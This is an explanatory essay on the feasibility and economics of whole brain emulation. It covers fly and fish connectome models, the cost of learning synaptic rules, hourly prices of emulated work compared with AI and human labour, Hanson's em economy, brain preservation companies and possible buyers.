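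Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. The team, which includes Shiu, combined his brain model with NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and converts it into commands for the body.

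| Part of the system | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| How taste and dust activate sensory neurons | Neurons identified in earlier research, with response rates chosen by hand |
| How activity spreads through the brain | The connectome, in the model by Shiu and colleagues |
| Vision | A separate connectome-based model, with little influence on behaviour |
| Commands to walk, turn, groom and feed | A few output neurons, with effects chosen by hand |
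| Leg and joint movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

When virtual dust activates the touch neurons in the antennae, the signal reaches the grooming neurons through the wiring mapped in the connectome. But the brain model only selects a behaviour, and the trained controllers carry it out. The demonstration used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its nerve cord.

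NeuroMechFly could already do much of what the video shows. According to EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate*, it can follow a moving object or walk towards a smell while avoiding obstacles. The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced by a short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward. The critique accepts that joining the two models was useful engineering, and Eon Systems agrees that the result doesn't prove wiring alone can produce a fly's full behaviour.

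### The male fly connectome and the video games

Eon's fly had no simulated nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns the brain's commands into leg movements. The male fly connectome includes both the brain and the cord, with more than 166,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announced the connectome's publication with the Janelia research campus on 3 September 2026, calls it the largest brain map to date. Mineault thinks the nerve cord could make a big difference, because modellers can now follow signals from the brain to the neurons that move the body.

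Within days, hobbyists were connecting the map to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a project in which each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operates the game's controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. In another project, Mario jumps and repeatedly walks into walls.

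Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't show a brain turning sensation into action. In one, a simulated fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said it had learned a single track and couldn't play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. Other projects train a flexible program to interpret the connectome's activity, or adjust the strengths of the connections until the fly plays well. Either kind of training can produce the skill whether or not the fly's wiring helps.

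Training can even compensate for using the wrong animal's connectome. In 2026, researchers gave a simulated fly body the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons and trained a separate network to convert the worm's motor activity into leg movements. The simulated fly walked realistically.

### Testing whether a model is faithful

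Scrambling the wiring is a simple test for any demonstration of this kind. If the behaviour survives, the connectome wasn't responsible for it. The feeding circuit in the model by Shiu and colleagues passed this test. Eon's account of its virtual fly doesn't include such a test.

A model that passed would still not be an emulation. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes a much higher standard, in which the program runs indefinitely, responds to new situations as the original fly would, and has internal workings accurate enough that biologists could experiment on it instead of on a fly. A model that handles feeding and grooming falls far short of that standard. The field has no agreed tests between these two standards, although Eon Systems says it is drafting a framework for measuring fidelity.

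Flies would also allow a test of whether a scan can capture an individual. Genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a preference for turning left or right. An experimenter could measure a fly's preference, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation turns the same way. This would be a small version of what a copy of a particular person has to achieve, and the test would be hard to pass by training a controller on flies in general.

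### Predicting activity in fish and mice

Most attempts to compare models on equal terms use recordings of brain activity. Young zebrafish are well suited to this because their brains are transparent and have only about 100,000 neurons. ZAPBench, released by Lueckmann and colleagues in 2025, contains two hours of activity from over 70,000 neurons in one fish, measured about once a second under nine experimental conditions. Modellers train their models on part of the data from eight conditions, then test how well they predict the rest of that data and the activity under the ninth condition, which is held out of training entirely.

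In one early attempt, Immer and colleagues trained a network on the raw video of the fish's brain. It predicted activity better than methods that track individual neurons when given a short stretch of past activity, but about equally well when given a longer one. Under the unseen condition, it predicted the next moment better than later ones. Training the network on two other fish first didn't help.

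A good score on ZAPBench would not make a model an emulation either. One measurement per second is too slow to show individual spikes, and the recordings are passive, so a model could do well with the wrong connections. The benchmark will be more useful once the wiring of the same fish is available, which in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected within about a year. Researchers could then give the wiring to one model but not another and measure how much the wiring improves predictions.

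A smaller fish study gives some reason for optimism. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a very simple model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

In mice, researchers can't record the whole brain. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons near the surface, or 1.4% of the total, twice a second. To emulate a mouse brain, modellers would have to work out how most neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. They could learn how to do this in smaller animals, or in small pieces of mouse cortex where they have both wiring and recordings.

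Existing mouse models show why matching one kind of recording isn't enough. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute modelled a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, using statistical estimates of the wiring. The simulated neurons fired at realistic rates and preferred particular directions of movement, as real ones do. In 2023 Rimehaug and colleagues found that the model didn't match the pattern of electrical currents recorded across the layers of the cortex. To reproduce that pattern, they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

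### The cost of learning how synapses change

None of the worm and fly models described here can learn as the animal does. The Doom project can stimulate dopamine neurons whenever the player is hurt, but the model learns nothing from this without a rule for how dopamine changes synapses, and the connectome doesn't contain that rule.

A scan shows the size of a synapse at one moment, but not whether it was growing or shrinking, or what activity had made it that size. Two brains whose synapses change according to different rules could look identical when scanned and then develop differently. To find the rules, researchers need many examples of how a neuron of a known type, in a known state, changes over time after receiving known inputs.

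The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that each measurement would cost $30 to $100, plus equipment, and take about half an hour of microscope time. Technicians would grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, preserve them after a chosen interval and measure their molecules under a microscope. Each measurement destroys the cell, so it captures only one point in time.

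| Measurements | Microscopes | Cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1 | about $5 million |
| 10^6 | 60 | about $100 million |
| 10^7 | 600 | $0.5 billion to $1 billion |
| 10^8 | 6,000 | $5 billion to $10 billion |

Nobody knows which row is right. According to the memo, researchers worked out the classic timing rule for one type of synapse from about a hundred recordings, and have fitted models of single chemical pathways to between 1,000 and 10,000. If the human brain has 100 to 1,000 types of neuron and each follows its own fairly simple rule, a million measurements would allow 1,000 to 10,000 per type, which may be enough. But the rules may also depend on circumstances such as the presence of dopamine or a stress hormone. Testing every combination of seven such factors, each present or absent, would multiply the number of measurements by 128, to about 10^8.

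The memo's range of $100 million to $10 billion is therefore wide mostly because the biology is poorly understood. The estimate also assumes that neurons in a dish change the same way as neurons in a brain, which may not be true. If the approach works, however, most of the expense would be one-off, because researchers could reuse the same rules for many brains, perhaps with adjustments for genetic differences.

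The main alternative is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse. The memo's estimate is based on a published simulation of about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a dendrite where many synapses form. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took around 2,400 processor-core hours. Lasting changes to a synapse take minutes to hours and involve many more kinds of molecule, which would multiply the computation by between 1,000 and 100,000, according to the memo. If someone rewrote the software for H100s, one virtual measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million on them, and a million measurements would cost $20 billion to $2 trillion.

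A simulation shows every molecule at every moment, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer virtual measurements than real ones, but at today's prices that isn't enough to close the cost gap. The simulation also needs reliable figures for how quickly the molecules react and how many of each there are, which researchers have to measure in a laboratory. Long-term memory also depends partly on genes that switch on in the cell's nucleus, far from the spine, so a model of the spine alone would miss them.

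### What more computing power would relieve

Molecular simulation would benefit most. If better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut its cost a thousandfold, a virtual measurement would cost $20 to $2,000, and the low end of that range is cheaper than a laboratory measurement. Researchers would still need some real neurons to check the results, and each batch takes one to three months to mature.

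More computing power would also help modellers fit their models to data. They could find thousands of parameter sets that match the recordings, rather than just one, and look for the experiment on which their predictions differ most. That would make each stimulation experiment more useful, but researchers would still have to perform it.

Emulation of small animals is already limited almost entirely by a lack of data. A single graphics processor can simulate a nervous system the size of a fly's. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the neurons of *C. elegans* to work out how each one responds to its inputs, and they expected the experiments to take thousands of hours. The larval stage of zebrafish is too short to stimulate all 100,000 neurons in one animal, however fast a computer analyses the results.

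## The price of an hour of emulated work

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that emulations would take over most work if they arrived before other human-level AI. His argument depends on price, because an employer will hire an emulation only if it costs less than a person or another program that can do the same job. On current hardware, an hour of emulated thought would cost roughly $8,000 to $40,000. A skilled human costs about $200 an hour, and a language model can do some of the same tasks for a few cents.

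### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which it plausibly would if its wages covered some minimum standard of living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work at once. If lawyers earn well above the minimum, the copy can borrow the money for its own computer and repay it from its earnings.

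She therefore keeps making copies, and their competition pushes wages down until another copy is no longer worth making. Even if only a few lawyers reason this way, pay for contract lawyers, human or emulated, falls close to the lowest wage that any capable emulation will accept. The number of lawyers rises, but many human lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of this one woman make up a large share of the profession.

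Hanson expected the same in trades that no emulation had yet learned. A copy could borrow money to train, and its family of copies could recover the cost as a software company does, by selling the result many times. He thought billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. Total wealth would rise, so humans who owned shares or land could grow richer while their wages collapsed. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes such a society in detail.

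For any of this to happen, people must be willing to be copied, lenders must be able to collect their debts, and governments must allow the copying. Above all, human thinking must still be scarce when emulations arrive, a condition Hanson made explicit in 1994. His scenario begins when computers match the brain's power but no one can yet program them to think as well as people do, and it ends when human-level AI arrives "at competitive hardware costs".

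Hanson had reason to expect a long wait for that AI. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he says he asked researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had come in that time. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability. At a steady pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries, but AI has since advanced much faster.

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson also argued that emulations would keep plenty of work even alongside strong software. He claimed that an old technology survives when the new one's advantage varies widely between jobs relative to its average. Builders still use wood decades after steel became cheap, while asphalt has almost entirely displaced gravel on busy roads. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expected human-style minds to remain better at much of it for a long time. Human minds are handicapped because chips improve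 and brains don't. He thought emulation would remove this handicap, and that emulated people might even take back jobs that computers had recently taken from humans. Because of this reasoning, he raised his estimate of the chance that his book would prove a useful guide from 5% to 80%.

His estimate assumed that no single team would invent a general AI that could do nearly every mental task; he called the idea that one would "pretty crazy". Several companies built language models over several years, which fits his picture of gradual progress. But the same few models now translate, write software and prove theorems, so one kind of program has spread to very different tasks much faster than his examples suggest.

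In a 2026 interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Hanson said he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the future in his book would be "put off for longer than I had hoped". He said emulations were not obviously the first kind of AI we would get, but he still saw a "substantial chance" that they would be the first to reach human level. He has a bet with the researcher Matthew Barnett on whether emulations will come before AGI built in other ways. In late 2024, the 71 forecasters who had answered Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, collectively gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

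### What an hour would cost

Hanson's blog post dates the start of the emulation economy to when emulations cost no more than the median human worker. They are far from that point in the central case of the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, where holding one learning emulation in memory takes 20,000 H100-equivalents. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so the emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour.

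An hour of thought costs $40,000 in chip rent if the emulation runs in real time, and $8,000 if it runs five times faster. Extra speed is nearly free up to that point because the operator rents the chips mainly for their memory, and much of their processing power would otherwise sit idle. The memo compares these prices with $200 an hour for a senior knowledge worker, so the emulation is 40 to 200 times as expensive.

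The price could be higher. The central case assumes that the emulation can lose many of its weaker synapses. Without that pruning, it would need about 44,000 chips and cost $88,000 an hour. The emulation might also run slower than real time. If the pruned version ran 15 times slower, as the recent simulation of the macaque's visual areas did, an hour of thought would cost $600,000.

A faithful emulation would presumably need to sleep too, since brains consolidate memories during sleep. With eight hours of sleep a day, the real-time price rises from $40,000 an hour to $60,000 per waking hour. An operator could avoid this increase by repeatedly restarting a well-rested copy, but each restart would erase whatever the copy had learned since the last one.

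These prices leave out the cost of making the emulation. Suppose a thousand copies of one person ran without a break for five years, or about 44 million hours in total. A $4 billion scan, the memo's target for expansion microscopy, would add about $90 to each hour. A $100 billion scan by electron microscopy would add $2,300. With ten copies, the figures would be $9,000 and $230,000. Mass copying therefore makes the scan affordable, as Hanson expected, but it doesn't reduce the rent on the chips.

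A better-suited machine could lower the rent. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 3.6 times the memory of an H100, so it would hold an emulation more cheaply at any rent below $7.20 an hour, although the emulation would run more slowly because it would use fewer chips. A computer with a lot of ordinary memory and modest processors might be cheaper still, but nobody has published a design for one or shown that it could keep up with real time.

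### When the price could reach a human wage

If an hour of emulated work costs P, an hour of human work costs W, and the cost of computing falls by a factor of g each year, the two costs will be equal after log(P/W) / log(g) years. This time depends heavily on g.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, "six times faster than compute". They must be comparing the rates on a logarithmic scale, because they also say the cost has fallen 54 times faster than that of electricity, and dividing 13 by 54 would imply that electricity had become more expensive. On a logarithmic scale, "six times faster" implies that the price of computing has fallen about 1.5-fold a year.

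Memory has probably improved more slowly. It grew 540-fold between the Earth Simulator of 2004 and El Capitan twenty years later, or 1.37-fold a year. This is only a rough guide, because it measures the size of the largest machines rather than the price of memory. Memory matters here because it determines how many chips an emulation needs.

The table applies both rates to several levels of detail, with the human wage fixed at $200 an hour.

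| Case | H100s | Cost per hour of thought | Years to reach $200 at 1.5-fold a year | Years at 1.37-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, every synapse updated at every step | 900,000 | $1.8 million | 22 | 29 |
| Learning, no pruning | 44,000 | $88,000 | 15 | 19 |
| Memo's central case, real time | 20,000 | $40,000 | 13 | 17 |
| Memo's central case, five times real time | 20,000 | $8,000 | 9 | 12 |
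| One byte per synapse, real time | 2,100 | $4,250 | 8 | 10 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, processing only | 15 | $30 | Already cheaper | Already cheaper |

If the emulation also has to track small molecules throughout each cell, as at the roadmap's level 6, it needs 10^25 FLOP/s. That would take about 150 billion H100s, costing $300 billion an hour, and closing the gap would take 52 years at an improvement of 1.5-fold a year. Nobody can sensibly project chip prices that far ahead, but the range from 8 to 52 years shows that uncertainty about biology affects the date more than uncertainty about chips does.

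The bottom row uses Carlsmith's estimate of the processing power enough to match the brain's abilities. Fifteen H100s could supply it for $30 an hour. At that price the comparison with human labour reverses, and Hanson's lawyer could undercut every human in her profession. But fifteen H100s have only 1.2 terabytes of fast memory, or one byte for every 140 synapses in a human brain, which is too little to store the brain's wiring. The $30 is therefore the hourly price of running some other program with human-level abilities, not an emulation.

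Hanson's own numbers have the same problem. In 1994 he assumed that a brain model would need 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. The processing would again take about fifteen H100s, but holding 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, in memory would take about 1,560 H100s and cost $3,100 an hour.

A shortage can also raise prices temporarily. Memory chips became scarce in 2026 as AI data centres bought more of them, and this affects emulation especially because it needs a lot of memory relative to processing. If the shortage doubled the price of the chips that hold an emulation, it would delay the break-even date by 1.7 years at the faster rate of improvement and 2.2 years at the slower one. A shortage that lasts a year or two therefore affects the date much less than the choice of neuron model does.

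The calculation also assumes a fixed human wage. If other AI pushed the price of the same work down to $2 an hour, emulations would take another 11 years to match that price at the faster rate.

### Competing with other AI

The memo takes the example of writing a 2,000-word document. A language model would produce about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), which cost three to nine cents at $10 to $30 per million. An emulated person would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, which makes the emulation over a million times more expensive.

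That comparison somewhat understates the language model's cost, because serious work involves reading, planning and revision as well as writing. But even if the model used a thousand times as many tokens, the document would cost only $30 to $90.

Comparing hardware avoids having to estimate how many tokens a task takes. By the memo's estimate, one running copy of a leading AI model occupies 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. If future models each needed a hundred chips, the same hardware could still run 200 copies. At today's rents, 8 to 16 chips cost $16 to $32 an hour, about the same as the hypothetical program in the bottom row of the table. So even a human-level program that ran on Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would cost roughly what AI companies already pay for the hardware to run one copy of a model, and that copy can serve many users at once.

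AI is also getting cheaper much faster than emulation could. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracked five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of achieving a given score had fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 a question, a drop of about 725-fold according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026).

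If both trends held for two years, AI at a fixed level of ability would become 169 times cheaper and emulation a little over twice as cheap, so the cost gap between them would widen about 75-fold. Benchmark costs may overstate how fast useful work gets cheaper, and a 13-fold annual fall can't last long. But there is reason to expect AI to keep getting cheaper faster than emulation, because AI developers can replace a model with a smaller one that works differently, as long as it scores as well. The makers of an emulation benefit from cheaper chips and better simulation software, but they can't switch to a more efficient way of producing answers because they have to preserve the brain's.

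The brain's method isn't especially efficient for office work. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, a 2026 essay on a short story about an uploaded worker, Belkin points out that brains were under no evolutionary pressure to suit modern jobs. He compares using simulated brains to write computer code with using human brains for long division. The uploaded workers in the story drive vehicles, write reports and translate, all jobs that AI is already automating. Belkin concludes that there will probably never be economic demand for the abilities of simulated brains.

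AI can't yet do everything a good employee does. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Hanson's argument about wood and steel relies on this kind of uneven performance, and an emulated researcher might do well where the models fell short. But Epoch AI can hire a human researcher for a small fraction of what an emulated one would cost. To win a large share of ordinary work, an emulation has to be cheaper than both humans and AI at the same tasks, but it would cost more than AI on the tasks AI does well and more than a human on the rest.

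Mass demand would therefore require AI to stall below human ability on a large share of work for a decade or more, while computing became 40 to 200 times cheaper. But a stall in AI might also slow the improvement of chips and make such a fall in prices less likely, because much of the current investment in chips comes from demand for AI.

Chip rents could also rise. Owners will lease a chip to whoever pays most, so anyone running an emulation has to pay as much as an AI company would earn from the same hardware. In Hanson's model, wages fall towards the cost of running one more copy. That cost stays high if AI companies can make better use of the chips, however many copies people want to make.

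### How many emulations the world could run

Hanson pictured billions of emulated people living in a single high-rise building, assuming nanomechanical computers that nobody has built. With existing chips, the building could hold only a few thousand.

The memo starts from a forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents of AI computing worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the total to about 47 million. If each pruned emulation needs 20,000 chips, the entire stock could run around 2,300 of them, or about 1,100 emulations without pruning. With 1% of the stock, operators could run 23, or 11 without pruning.

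If 2,300 emulations ran in real time and worked sixteen hours every day, they would do as much work in a year as about 6,700 full-time employees. At five times real time, they would do the work of about 34,000. Either way, they would use every AI chip in the world. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that the same kind of hardware could soon support nearly two billion AI agents, or more than 800,000 for each emulation. That estimate assumes that the agents use cheap models, so many of them would be much less capable than a person.

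The emulation count is rough because an "H100-equivalent" measures speed, not memory. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI processors called TPUs, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per TPU. But each TPU would need 200 gigabytes of fast memory to hold as much of a brain as 2.5 H100s.

Epoch AI has begun publishing an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year, nearly twice as fast as its raw computing power. The index is designed for language models, whose needs differ from a brain's. If capacity for emulations had grown as fast as the index, the total would be about 4,100 instead of 2,300.

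If the stock of chips kept expanding 2.6-fold a year, it could run a million emulations in a little over six years, well before the break-even dates for most cases in the table. The stock grows faster than chip prices fall because companies spend more on chips every year. A government or a very rich buyer who didn't care about the price could therefore run many emulations long before an ordinary employer would want one.

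### Shrinking an emulation by distillation

Distillation might narrow the gap between the $40,000 emulation and the $30 program. AI developers often use this technique to train a small network to imitate a large one. The makers of an emulation could record what it does and train a much smaller network on the recordings. If the small network behaved like the original at a thousandth of the cost, an hour of its work would cost $40.

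The training data could come from the emulation's behaviour or from its internal activity. If each of its 86 billion neurons fired once a second, the emulation would produce 86 billion spikes of data every second. If the brain divides into regions with well-defined inputs and outputs, engineers could train a small network to replace each region and check it against the spikes the region sends to its neighbours. The memo's author thinks this could be fast and fairly cheap. Nobody knows whether the brain divides this way, since most regions exchange signals with many others.

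Behaviour carries far less information. A person who talks without stopping produces about 9,000 words an hour, so at $40,000 an hour each word costs more than $4. A billion words, a small amount for training a language model, would take 111,000 hours of emulated speech and cost $4.4 billion.

The other difficulty is the time needed to record training data. A network could probably learn to predict the emulation's next few seconds from short recordings. To learn how a person's beliefs and skills develop over years, it may need recordings of those years, and one year of continuous emulation costs $350 million at real-time speed, or $70 million at five times that speed. Adding machines lets the engineers record more lives, but ten years of any one life would still take two years to record at the faster speed. The memo's author could not work out how much cheaper distillation would make an emulation,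 and doubts that a distilled copy could reproduce long-term behaviour in any reasonable time.

Whether the result would count as an emulation depends on which of these methods the engineers used. A network built region by region could count as a coarser emulation if its regions exchanged the right signals, silencing one had the same effect as silencing the corresponding part of the brain, and the network changed with experience as the brain does. A network trained only on behaviour would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary, and its account of any memory that never came up during recording would be made up.

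For ordinary work that may not matter, because an employer wants a good contract and doesn't care how closely the program that wrote it resembles a brain. But then the employer has little reason to start with a brain scan. As Belkin points out, developers can distil human abilities without simulating anybody. Companies already train AI on what people write, and they can record experts at work for much less than it costs to scan a brain and emulate it for years. Distillation could still make a copy of a particular person cheaper for someone who wants that person.

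## Who would pay for an emulation

At 40 to 200 times the cost of a skilled human, emulated workers would attract very few employers. But some buyers wouldn't care about that comparison, because they want something that neither an employee nor an AI system can supply. The argument that emulation will have only niche demand, which the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition also makes, runs roughly as follows:

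1. For any ordinary job, either an AI system or a living person can do the work at least as well as an emulation.
2. That AI system or living person costs less.
3. Employers choose the cheaper of two workers who do the job equally well.
4. Emulations will therefore sell only for uses that require a copy of a brain as such, because the buyer wants its identity, its values or its biology.

An argument against buying emulations must cover living workers as well as AI, because current AI models still fail at much of what good employees do. At today's prices, an emulation would cost more than a living worker, though this would no longer be true if computing became far cheaper and wages did not fall. Some customers prefer a human even when a machine is cheaper, but they can hire a living one.

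The conclusion doesn't establish how large the market for the remaining uses is. If one in ten dying people wanted an emulation and could afford it, that market would not be niche. To show that demand will be small, one must also show that few people would want these uses at the likely price, or that something cheaper would serve them nearly as well. This is the weakest part of the argument, and the answer differs by use.

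According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Jacob Cannell gave two motives for pursuing emulation in a talk at an Oxfordshire meeting: to continue a person's life and to put uploaded brains to work. He argued that an emulation must cost no more than AGI, including both the scan and the running costs. That test is fair for emulations meant to work, but it is too strict for those meant to continue a life, because no AGI, however cheap, can replace the person who wants to go on living.

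### Survival of a particular person

Someone paying to survive as an emulation needs the most faithful kind, with their own brain's wiring, most of their memories and the ability to learn. A copy that couldn't learn would be a poor purchase for anyone hoping for decades more of life, since it couldn't remember the previous day.

Running one emulation in real time costs about $350 million a year at today's chip rents. But if rents fell 1.5-fold every year, each year's bill would be two-thirds of the last, and all future bills together would come to only about $1.05 billion. About 98% of that would fall in the first ten years. If rents stopped falling after that, each further year would cost about $6 million. A person with somewhat more than $5 billion could therefore afford both a $4 billion scan, if engineers ever reach that target, and a very long run.

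Nobody sells emulations yet. The nearest product is brain preservation, in which a company stores a customer's brain in the hope that someone will later revive or emulate it. Most of the figures below come from Max Harms's *Nectome* (2026), an account of a visit to one of these companies in March 2026. Harms is an AI safety researcher who has bought two of the company's discount cards, so he has a stake in its success. Prices for Sparks Brain Preservation come from its *Services* page.

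| Provider | Price | People preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Cryonics Institute | $28,000 | About 250 |
| Sparks Brain Preservation | $45,000 for the brain, $100,000 for the whole body | 21 |
| Alcor | $80,000 for the head, $200,000 for the whole body | About 250 |
| Nectome | $250,000 | None by April 2026 |

The Cryonics Institute and Alcor took about fifty years to reach those totals. Harms estimates that all providers together preserve fewer than 50 people a year. The Cryonics Institute charges far less than Alcor but hasn't attracted more customers, which suggests that price isn't the main thing keeping people away. The comparison is imperfect because Alcor also sends an emergency team to dying members.

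Nectome hopes to do much better by preserving brains well enough for a microscope to trace every connection. It was already seeking customers in 2018, when one of its founders told MIT Technology Review, in *A startup is pitching a mind uploading service*, that "product-market fit is people believing that it works". That year 25 people were on its waiting list, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*, including Altman, who now runs OpenAI and had paid a refundable deposit of £7,500. The deposits totalled more than $200,000, according to Korosec (2018), *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*. MIT's Media Lab ended its contract with the company after the publicity.

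Harms roughly estimates the market for Nectome's service. He supposes that 50 million people could afford it, that 2% of them die each year, and that half of those deaths can be planned for. That leaves 500,000 potential customers a year. If one in a thousand accepted the idea, Nectome would have 500 customers and $125 million in revenue a year. But the one-in-a-thousand rate is a guess, and 500 customers a year is at least ten times the number of people the whole industry now preserves.

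These sales are an imperfect guide to demand for emulation. The customers are buying storage and a chance of revival by any method that works, and they have not paid for a scan or a computer. Harms expects about $30,000 of each Nectome fee to go into a fund for long-term storage. If that fund earned 3% a year above inflation and spent 1% on storage, it would hold about $217,000 in today's money after a century. If a scan and a computer still cost more than that, somebody else would have to pay for the emulation.

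But many people who decline preservation presumably doubt that it works, and their doubts might not last. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* suggests a credible case that preservation keeps memories intact would persuade many sceptics. The Brain Preservation Foundation and the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes emulation, jointly offer $100,000 to the first team to read a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. Nobody had won by the end of 2025, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). An emulated mouse that remembered its training would be even more persuasive, and might change demand more than any fall in price.

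The scan destroys the brain, so a healthy person who wanted a back-up would have to die to make one. Somebody with weeks to live has much less to lose, which limits the market mainly to the dying. Nectome's founder, Aurelia Song, writes in *Less Dead* (2026) that preservation has to begin within twelve minutes of death. Customers must therefore travel to the company's centre and use medical aid in dying, which in Oregon is open only to people with less than six months to live. This excludes anyone who dies suddenly. Song also lets customers refuse destructive uploading, or postpone it until a thousand other people have been uploaded, so she evidently expects some of them to want preservation without emulation.

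Medicine competes for the same buyers. In August 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. The post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* discusses this claim. If he is right, far fewer people will have emulation as their only alternative to death. Preserved people might also prefer to have their original bodies repaired, if that ever becomes possible.

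An AI program that imitates someone from their writings and recordings is a much cheaper alternative to an emulation. ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists such "mindclones" as already available, though only in unconscious form. A mindclone might satisfy a grieving family, but it wouldn't help a dying person who wants to wake up again. A bad emulation might not help that person either. MIT's McGovern Institute quotes a researcher who worries that people could harm themselves by giving up their health or agency for a digital model that isn't really them. Buyers couldn't check beforehand whether an emulation would really be them, and friends who talked to it afterwards could judge only its behaviour.

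### Neuroscience and drug testing

A laboratory would pay for an emulation to run experiments that nobody can do on a living brain. It could give the emulation a drug, restart it from the same state without the drug, and compare the two runs, which would be more closely matched than any two patients. A generic brain would be enough, and a frozen one might be enough for studying fast-acting effects.

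However, the chemistry would have to be much more detailed than in a copy made for survival. Psychiatric drugs act on receptors and transporters, most of which the moderately detailed model leaves out. At the roadmap's level 6, which tracks small molecules throughout each cell, emulating a whole human brain would cost about $300 billion an hour, and emulating one cubic millimetre roughly $250,000. A drug company interested in emulation would probably start with a small piece of brain or a mouse.

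A buyer who wanted an emulation for medical research would also have other options. *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (Huang, 2026) describes mice with grafts of human cells whose fibres spread through the animals' brains. Researchers can use these mice to study conditions such as cerebral palsy in a new way. Bexorg, a company spun out of Yale, connects donated human brains to machines that pump in oxygenated fluid and remove waste. It also keeps the brains under anaesthetic, and their neurons show little coordinated firing (Irzyk, 2026, *This Week In Science*). Researchers can use such a brain to study what a drug does to human tissue, but not what it does to mood or memory.

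Donors and investors are also paying for models that predict brain activity without copying a brain. Stanford University announced one in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to scan about 100 people for a total of 14,000 hours over five years and train an AI model on the results. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for it, and Stanford won't disclose how much. In July 2026 the start-up Hemispheric raised $52 million for an AI model that reads the brain non-invasively, as Dina (2026) reported in *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M*. By the definition used here, both models are simulations. They can't show which synapse a drug changed, but building them doesn't require a dead brain or large numbers of microscopes.

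A faithful human emulation would raise an ethical problem that a slice of tissue doesn't. At the 2023 workshop, Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety presented emulations as an easy case for AI welfare because they are so similar to humans. If he is right, a company that tests drugs on an emulated person would need that person's consent and have to worry about side effects, so it would lose much of the convenience it was paying for. Neuroscientists already support connectomes and fly models, but they seem to need small animals and partial models rather than whole humans.

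### Trusted researchers during the development of AI

Some people want emulations so that humans can keep up with AI. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, presented a plan for this at the 2023 workshop and discussed it later that year with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The plan is to upload AI safety researchers and then "simply" run them faster. An AI system might do the same research, but its developers would have to trust it, and a copied human might deserve more trust than a language model.

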